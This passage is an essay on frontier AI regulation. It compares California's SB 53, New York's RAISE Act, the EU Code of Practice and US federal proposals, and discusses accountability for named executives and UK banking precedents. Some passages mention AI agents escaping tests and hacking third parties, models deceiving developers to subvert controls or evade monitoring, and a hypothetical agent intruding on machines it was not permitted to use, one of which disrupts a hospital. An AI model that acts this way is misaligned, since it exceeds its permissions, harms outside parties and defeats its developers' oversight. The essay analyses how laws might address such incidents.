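In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the general trade-off between the two. Specific rules give developers more certainty than principles do and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change and suit cases where the regulator doesn't know which conduct would best achieve its aim.

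Companies can evade both rules and principles. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers may keep their models just below a law's computing threshold. A company facing a principle can argue about what "effective" means, and it will often win if the regulator lacks expertise. The regulator needs that expertise in every case involving a principle, whereas with a rule it needs most of it when writing or updating the text.

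Most real duties lie in between. A legislature could keep the principle about effective precautions and require that they include cutting test machines off from the internet. It could also leave such details to a regulator, a standards body or the company. Schuett and colleagues therefore ask how far each duty should be specified, and by whom. They consider these questions separately for nine safety practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, because the answers can differ between practices and change over time.

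They make three recommendations. Policymakers should start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules where those are already possible. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply. Governments should also urgently build the capacity to regulate. The law should probably become more specific as governments learn.

### Which assumptions hold in 2026

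These recommendations depend on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects them might prefer more rules. The first four are that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to invent better ones, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The other three are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

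The assumption about incentives looks stronger than it did in 2024, now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and several rivals have given themselves room to relax their own commitments. Ignorance of the risks is a more mixed case. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, an agent that escaped from a test and hacked an unrelated third party was mostly hypothetical. Several developers have since disclosed incidents of this kind, so a legislator could now write some sensible rules for isolating tests. Rules for models that help to design their own successors would be much harder to write.

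Safety practices have also matured unevenly. Enough developers now publish safety frameworks that a law can require one. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found few numerical thresholds in those frameworks, so legislatures have few to copy into law. Developers probably still lead in inventing safeguards because they have the models and the staff, but their lead is smaller in noticing failures, since independent researchers discovered some agent breakouts before the companies disclosed them.

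Regulators should have better information than in 2024, because some laws now compel developers to report. But Ball and Ramakrishnan still described the US government as short of expertise in 2025. The burden of legal uncertainty depends on whom the law covers, since a company that spends billions on computing can afford lawyers to interpret a vague duty, while a start-up may not be able to.

The least tested assumption is that regulators can judge precautions they could not have designed. This is plausible, since a transport inspector can tell that a coach's brakes are bad without being able to build a coach. But the American laws in force mostly require developers to publish their precautions, without requiring an official to approve them. A legislature that adopts the principles without the close oversight gets something like self-regulation, with fines for companies that break their own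 rules. California's law shows what that approach can achieve and what its limits are.

### A duty under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

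A large developer must write and publish a safety framework explaining how it approaches a list of topics. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026) summarises the list, which includes the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, the protection of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents, and the internal governance that ensures all of this happens. The framework must also cover risks from models that only the developer's own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This matters because staff may work with a model for months before any customer sees it.

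The Act then requires the company to comply with what it has published. Suppose a developer's framework promises that it will test every new model for the ability to evade monitoring before its engineers start using the model, but the engineers skip the test. Before 2026, the state would probably have had to show that the company had deceived someone in order to penalize it. Now the breach itself is unlawful, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty even if the model turns out to be harmless.

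This turns a broad aim into something a court can apply. The legislature requires developers to manage catastrophic risks, the developer turns this into procedures, and the state enforces them. The developer can still change its procedures, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the company in the example could have dropped the test from its framework and then lawfully skipped it, but it would have had to disclose and explain the change.

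A developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the steps they took under their framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use.

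The deadlines for reporting incidents are the clearest example of specific rules in the Act. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. As enacted, SB 53 covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face injures nobody,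 so it could fall outside the Act unless the agents had also deceived their developer in this way.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would close much of this gap. It uses the same four categories but drops the injury condition for loss of control and access to weights.

### Does the law reward weak frameworks?

SB 53 gives cautious developers a legal reason to promise less. The Act requires them to address each topic but mostly lets them decide what to commit to. A developer that commits to twenty demanding tests can break the law by failing to carry out any one of them, while a developer that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" can hardly break it.

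Companies can also keep their more ambitious commitments out of the legal document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company may reasonably do this to try out a practice before it risks a fine for getting it wrong. But the state may then be unable to enforce the promises the public knows best.

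Publication limits the damage from a thin framework because journalists, customers and rivals can read it, and a court hearing a negligence case could compare it with what other developers do. These pressures are modest, as the mixed record of transparency rankings suggests.

A better answer is for someone other than the developer to set a minimum. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give an Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would require a review of them at least once a year. This would make it harder to comply with an empty document. However, the bill still refers to the developer's own risk thresholds, and its text would allow an Under Secretary to ask for only a paragraph on each topic. The strength of the minimum would depend on regulations that have not been written.

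### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor signed it in December 2025, the legislature amended it to follow SB 53 closely, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

The EU's AI Act instead places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, belongs in this category. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives few details on how to meet these duties. Those are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

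A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to do so by some other adequate means. The law states the principle, the Code provides something close to rules, and a company can propose its own method if it is willing to defend it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
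|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others that the Commission designates; no revenue test |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish it and follow it | Large developers must publish it and follow it | Signatories must follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
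| Report on a new model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | Signatories send it to the AI Office by the time of release |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Main authority | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | AI Office of the European Commission |

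The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. It can send a first report with the facts it has and add the rest later. This seems sensible, because other people may need to protect themselves from a spreading cyberattack long before the investigation ends.

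All these periods start when the developer learns of the incident. Suppose an agent breaks into another company on 1 March and its developer notices on 20 March. If the incident qualifies, the report is due on 23 March in New York and on 4 April in California. Poor monitoring therefore delays the deadline, so a short reporting period achieves little without a duty to monitor agents.

Demand for faster reporting of safety incidents is growing. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about such incidents within 48 hours of detection, National Law Review reports. The request is not legally binding.

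Other states have chosen different duties. Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has opted for whistleblower protections and internal channels for reporting risks.

### Covering models or covering companies

All of these laws rely at least partly on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a mistake. They trace the problem to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The drafters wanted a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research had shown that models become especially dangerous at that threshold.

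In the same month as the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which worked through a problem before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks with more computing power and time to think, none of which counts as training. OpenAI also made a much smaller version, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

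Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and 1 × 10²⁵ to refine it. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just under the American threshold. But the developer also used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to generate some of the training material with a second model. If these count, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that crash and restart, models that keep learning after release, and models whose design another AI system discovered. Two states could adopt the same threshold and still disagree about which models it covers.

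As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies exceed a threshold that legislators set for frontier developers. The law then burdens firms that pose no unusual risk and diverts the attention of a regulator that has few experts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change too quickly to regulate one at a time. This approach would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or someone stealing a secret training method. Such a law could still include some requirements for particular models.

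Using a spending threshold to decide which companies the laws cover also leaves gaps. A small team can adapt a powerful model whose weights are public, or steal one, while spending far less than a frontier laboratory. An efficient newcomer may build a dangerous model before it reaches the threshold. The threshold could also cover a carmaker that spends heavily on self-driving research but doesn't create the risks these laws address.

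A legislature can apply the law to companies that meet both the computing test and the spending test, or to companies that meet either one. Requiring both excludes the carmaker, but it also excludes the efficient newcomer and the next o1-mini, because falling below either threshold is enough to be exempt. If meeting one test is enough, the law covers more of these cases but also more companies that pose little risk. American drafters have mostly required both for the heavier duties.

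Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would keep the Act from covering too many companies as computing gets cheaper. But better training methods may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with too few operations to meet the thresholds, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

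### Who can afford to comply

The objection that regulation favours incumbents depends largely on where the thresholds are set. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on its new models and report critical incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also need a framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessments.

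Suppose the framework and the audit cost $10 million a year, an invented figure. A company that only just qualifies as large spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so compliance would add 3% to its spending, compared with 0.3% for a company that only just qualifies as very large. The relative burden is ten times greater for the smaller company, which supports the objection. But a 3% increase is unlikely to drive it out of the business, and a typical start-up would owe nothing.

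The costs could be higher if each state had its own version of the law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore mostly a growth forecast and provides little evidence of a small developer's compliance costs.

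Incumbents may gain more from their influence over the standards than from the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would require frameworks to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the largest developers invented many of those. A newcomer with a different but equally safe approach might have to explain itself at length, while an established company could cite its existing practices. A principle helps the newcomer here, as long as the regulator can recognise that the newcomer's approach is safe.

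### The federal choices

By early December 2026, Congress had several competing proposals and had passed none. Most would require safety frameworks and incident reports. The proposals differ over who writes the standard, who can stop a model and what happens to state law.

Under a very broad principle in the FRONTIER Act, the outside body would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the likelihood and size of both. The principle is flexible, but the assessor would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Two competent assessors could easily disagree, and a developer that expected enormous benefits from its model could argue for accepting a great deal of risk.

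Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers a more specific standard. Her six-principle framework includes enforceable safety standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would develop. It also calls for independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. This list would cover many events that hurt nobody, and it would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. The drawback is that NIST would need to know enough to write good standards and keep them up to date.

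Anthropic's draft bill would leave more to the developer. A covered company would test its models, publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. Anthropic's June framework would cover a company that develops very large models and either has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on research.

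Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most sharply over who has to act first in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and the developer could then challenge the order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to go to a federal judge in Washington, and the model could keep running until the judge ordered otherwise. Anthropic's approach carries less risk of a wrongful shutdown but more risk of delay. Both proposals would stop other federal agencies from suspending models on the same grounds, which would protect developers from ad hoc pressure.

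Only insiders are likely to know that a company has skipped a test it promised to run. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included protections for whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill introduced in July for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

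### Floors and ceilings

The most contested issue is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Federal law can set a ceiling, which prevents states from imposing stricter requirements, or a floor, which allows them to.

Attempts to set a federal ceiling on state AI laws have met strong opposition. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June 2026 draft contained a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, was narrower. It would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the core of SB 53 and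 the RAISE Act, so the bill would have displaced much of the law states had already written. It would not have affected rules for deployers, protections for children or general law such as negligence.

On 19 November, Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum standard for the states instead of a maximum. State laws that protect people better than the federal law would survive, and weaker ones would be overridden. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release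 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic's draft would still override some state laws in the same three areas.

A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. Suppose a federal law gave developers five days to report any loss of control, and a state gave them three days but only required a report if someone was injured. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. If Congress doesn't settle this, courts will have to, and developers could spend years unsure which rules apply.

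Even so, there is a good case for a federal floor while the risks are changing this fast. California's definition of an incident may already be too narrow, and New York has tried a deadline one-fifth as long as California's. A ceiling would end such experiments and lock in any mistakes Congress made in its first attempt. Developers would have a stronger claim to a single national standard if it were at least as demanding as the best state law. Keith reported that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made a similar point at a December panel, saying Congress should match the strongest protections that states have established.

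Any federal law will need votes from both parties. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Trahan's revision makes her bill more attractive to Democrats but may lose the support of Representative Obernolte, its Republican co-author. National Law Review predicts that Congress will become far less likely to preempt the state laws, which would remain the baseline.

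The White House has other ways to discourage those laws. In February 2026, it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which died in the state Senate, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In a December 2025 executive order, the president had already directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC says he has no authority to override such laws himself. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, so those cases did not settle how well a state law would hold up.

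## Naming who is responsible inside the company

The laws described so far mostly place duties on companies. But a company acts through its staff, and a large one can break the law without any single employee having decided to. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments and later extended the argument to bank failures and oil spills.

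In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts that fining the company is necessary but objects to relying on fines alone, because that treats everyone inside as equally guilty or equally innocent. If a regulator fines a developer for a reckless release, the engineer who warned against it and the manager who ignored her share the disgrace equally, so neither learns that warnings are worth giving.

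### Excuses and their limits

People in large organisations often say that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. Thompson points out that this excuse would clear everyone, leaving nobody responsible. Executives also plead ignorance. Thompson replies that an executive can be responsible even if she didn't foresee the exact mistake, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because her staff were under pressure to finish quickly.

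It also helps to ask who skipped a particular precaution, rather than who caused all the harm. Nobody may be responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but someone skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, an investigator can find out who cancelled the second round of tests on an AI agent, even if they may never establish who caused its attack on a hospital.

Even so, the harm may be far greater than all the individuals' faults combined. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance to find and repair weaknesses in how the organisation makes decisions. Those weaknesses are harder to repair when an inquiry names nobody. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for findings such as "information was not shared". Anyone trying to prevent a repeat needed to know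 who had failed to share it, and why, to work out which jobs to change.

### One release decision

In a hypothetical example, a developer has built an agent that manages companies' computers. A test engineer runs it 400 times on a practice network, and in six runs (1.5%) it enters a machine it has no permission to use.

The head of risk has to work out what this means for customers. She expects them to run the agent 10,000 times a day, which would produce about 150 intrusions. A monitoring program stopped 98% of intrusions in trials, so about three a day would get through. She thinks this is tolerable because the intrusions in the tests did no damage. The head of safety, who can refuse the release, allows it on condition that use stays below 10,000 runs a day, and the chief executive signs.

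Two months later, the sales department has increased use to 100,000 runs a day. About 30 intrusions now get through daily, and one of them shuts down a hospital's booking system. The engineer had reported all six failures, the head of risk had stated her assumptions, and the head of safety had set a limit. The chief executive had relied on all three, but the sales director had never heard of the limit.

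To trace what happened, an investigator would need a record from each step:

| Step | Who did it | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Test engineer | The exact version of the model, the settings, all 400 results, and any tests that someone decided to skip |
| Judging the remaining risk | Head of risk | The estimate, the assumptions behind it, and any disagreement from colleagues |
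| Allowing or refusing the release | Head of safety | The decision, its conditions, and who must enforce each condition |
| Signing | Chief executive | The documents she read and any objection she overruled |

With these records, the investigator would soon see that the head of safety set a limit without making anyone responsible for enforcing it. The company could fix this by naming a person who must approve any increase in use. Without the records, the investigator would probably suspect the engineer, because her name is on the tests.

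The version number matters because developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release. If this developer kept training the model after testing it, the test results would describe a version that no customer used. The staff should also write the records at the time of each decision, because after an accident people tend to remember their warnings better than their approvals.

### Officers, checkers and whistleblowers

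Industry proposals already include several ways to do this. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, would require each covered developer to name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying out its safety framework. Before releasing a frontier model, the company would have to confirm that it had put its safety framework into practice. It would also have to certify its compliance on a public website. The law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though the company would have 30 days to correct them.

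In the example, these rules would have given investigators one officer to question about the missing enforcement. The company would also have had to publish a summary of its tests and their results when it released the model. But the proposal's five-year retention rule covers only the frameworks and their updates, so the full test records and the risk memo might no longer exist when investigators asked for them. The proposal also doesn't require that the officer be able to stop a release.

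A separate checking team could have caught the problem earlier by comparing actual use with the limit. The White House Accord calls for such a team and for an independent board committee that receives its reports. National Law Review notes that the committee moves safety decisions beyond the technology department. This matters when a company has a strong financial reason to release a model despite unresolved risks. The checking team should be able to report directly to the committee, because a chief executive who receives the findings first can soften them.

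These arrangements fail if the records are false, or if everyone who reads them chooses to do nothing. Employees then need a safe way to report problems without going through their managers. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to describe how staff can raise concerns about the framework and how the company protects them from retaliation. California's SB 53 already prohibits retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales analyst who noticed that use had passed the limit would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law.

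Whistleblowers' anonymity also depends on executives not trying to identify them. Barclays' chief executive, James Staley, tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank in 2016, and British regulators fined him £642,430. The regulators also required the bank to report every year on how it handled whistleblowing, with personal statements from the managers in charge (Brearley, *Barclays boss fined more than £640,000 in whistleblowing case*).

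### The British regime for senior bankers

The Staley case was the first the two regulators brought under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, Britain's attempt to solve the problem of many hands in finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime first covered banks, in 2016, and later insurers and most other financial firms.

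Under the regime, a regulator must approve anyone who takes one of a bank's most senior jobs, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. Keller and Kokkinis (2022) explain in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* that these documents help regulators assign responsibility to particular managers after a failure. The bank must assign certain duties, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a specific person. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the business they run, so a manager who did so is not at fault merely because something went wrong.

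The firm certifies each year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs, and these staff do not need a regulator's approval. A firm hiring someone for a senior or certified job must get references covering the previous six years, which makes it harder for people with bad records to move quietly from one bank to another.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* in 2020. In the survey for it, 94% of responding senior managers said that the regime had changed behaviour for the better. They were giving a regulator their opinion of its own rules, and the PRA itself advised caution. The Banking Standards Board's separate survey of bank employees found a smaller change. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took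 responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, although the survey's population also widened.

The clearest practical benefit is that supervisors now know whom to ask. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, and in letters to firms they increasingly ask for the name of the senior manager who will deal with a particular risk. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Some had noticed clearer records of how firms made decisions. Others described a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers called in lawyers or avoided risk. Most interviewees thought the regime had done little to deter recruits, which weakens the complaint AI developers might make that personal accountability would put people off joining them.

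Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. In the roughly four and a half years to October 2020, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined senior managers for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA oversaw about 7,850 senior management posts at the time. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether low enforcement meant the regime was failing or preventing misconduct. Hickman (2023) offers another explanation, that regulators gain more by pursuing companies because companies have more money and individuals take enforcement more personally.

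The British bank TSB was fined a total of £48.5 million for the disruption that followed when it moved customers to a new computer system in 2018. The law firm Linklaters reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, less than 0.2% of that sum. According to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, he failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised an outsourced IT arrangement. An AI developer's safety officer could be in a similar position if a contractor ran safety tests badly.

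Regulation Tomorrow's *Senior Managers* reports that in July 2025 the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), imposed a much larger fine of £1,049,500 on a Mr Alba, who had given it false and misleading information. The FCA also restricted his future work in the industry. Fines depend on many things, including income, so these cases can't establish a pattern. But it is probably easier to prove that someone lied than that they supervised badly, which is a reason to make executives sign specific factual statements.

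The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the annual certificates from primary legislation and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. Firms with many certified employees had complained of having to make thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The government and regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden but keep individual accountability for senior managers. Legislators writing rules for AI could reasonably conclude that naming a few people with real authority is better than certifying every engineer.

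### What American executives sign

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States relied more on signed certifications from executives. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that its filings contain no material misstatements or omissions. They must also certify that they have evaluated the controls meant to bring important information to them, and that they have told the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014, *SOX after Ten Years*). These certifications make it hard for an executive to claim ignorance later.

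Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the whole act. They found that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but the research could not reliably show that the act was the reason, and the evidence on its overall costs and benefits was inconclusive. The act also created a new regulator for auditors and gave independent audit committees control over hiring auditors, so any improvement may not have come from the signatures.

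Checking whether a certificate is true can cost far more than signing it. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's financial controls and, at larger companies, requires an auditor to vouch for that assessment. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that in a small sample of companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from the auditor's check.

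A company can also follow all its procedures and still be wrong. A University of Delaware professor told a House panel that "compliance is not the same as accuracy," Thomson Reuters reported. The developer in the release example could truthfully have certified that it followed every step of its framework.

Certification may work less well for AI than for financial accounts, because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, while there is no agreed way to measure the danger that remains in a model. It is almost impossible to prove a chief executive wrong if she certifies that the risk is acceptable, but an investigator can check a certified statement that her staff ran a list of tests on the released version and that the report includes every failure. A law could require both statements as long as it kept them separate, so that a vague judgement did not hide a false statement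 of fact.

### How far directors answer for safety

Directors can replace a chief executive, so their legal duties matter too. In an ordinary American corporation, such as Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, directors owe those duties to the company and its shareholders, but the duties can still cover safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A frontier developer's board that never asked for reports on dangerous capabilities might face a similar claim. But shareholders bring such lawsuits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not the victims. Directors who set up a serious monitoring system and then make a poor decision are also much harder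 to sue.

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls AI companies' use of this form "ethics-washing" and argues that their missions are vague enough to justify almost anything. Delaware law requires these corporations to report on their public benefit every two years but doesn't require them to publish the report, and it lets only shareholders sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Marquis would require measurable goals in the company's governing documents and an ethics officer who can halt a product and go directly to the board.

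At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about safety. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. These duties are unusually strong on paper. The attorneys general also supervise charities, so someone other than a shareholder can act if the Foundation neglects its purpose. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all the business's directors also sat on the Foundation's board, which made the two boards less likely to challenge each other.

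Formal control may also give a board little power in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company and used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. The board had complained about his candour and did not cite a dangerous model, but directors who wanted to stop a release would face the same threat.

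Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence over a release, because its known power is to choose directors, who supervise the executives. The trust's agreement is secret, so outsiders can't tell what the trustees must do if those directors ignore a danger, or who could make the trustees do it. Anthropic has also published a "constitution" of principles for its Claude models, but Yoshino and Lemos endorse a colleague's criticism that it has no enforcement mechanism.

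### Blame without power

Naming people can make scapegoating worse. A chief executive who has to sign a certificate will probably want one from the head of risk first, and the head of risk will want one from the test engineer. After an accident, the chief executive can point to signatures from people with less power than she has. The British rules guard against this by requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps when they delegate. In the release example, the chief executive would have to show that she gave the engineer enough time and checked that somebody was enforcing the limit.

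Defensive paperwork is harder to prevent. Long memos waste time, but it is worse if staff stop recording their doubts for fear that a lawyer might find them later. A regulator can reduce this danger by treating a missing record as more serious than an embarrassing one, and by giving credit to managers who recorded a disagreement and dealt with it. Keller and Kokkinis warn that firms may reduce good culture to ticking boxes, and that enforcement can do harm if it is too weak or too harsh.

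A signature also means little if the person signing could not have refused. Thompson thinks overseers need both independence and knowledge, and admits the two can conflict. A head of safety whose bonus depends on the release date knows the model well but is under pressure to approve it, while an outside director may be free of that pressure but know too little to ask the right questions. A company could combine the two by having an insider who can object and an outside committee that protects her. This would spread responsibility across even more people, but Thompson accepts that if each has a precisely defined job.

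To judge whether the named officer has real power, a regulator could ask whether she has ever delayed a release, who sets her budget, and whether the chief executive can dismiss her without the board's agreement. The law could also require anyone who overrules her objection to sign the release in her place and give reasons. Under such a rule, OpenAI's leaders could still overrule their Safety Advisory Group, but they could not later claim to have relied on its advice.

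## Dividing and tracing responsibility along the AI supply chain

A named safety officer can answer for what her own company did. But when a hospital's software gives a dangerous answer, the cause may lie in a model that another company trained, or in data that a third company sold to the model's developer. An investigator then has to trace the cause through several firms, some of which have never heard of each other.

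### Who knows and controls what

The table below draws on BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a position paper from a trade group for business software companies, and on *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), a university study that Microsoft helped to fund. The table adds the firms that supply data and computing power.

| Firm | What it usually knows | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
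|---|---|---|---|
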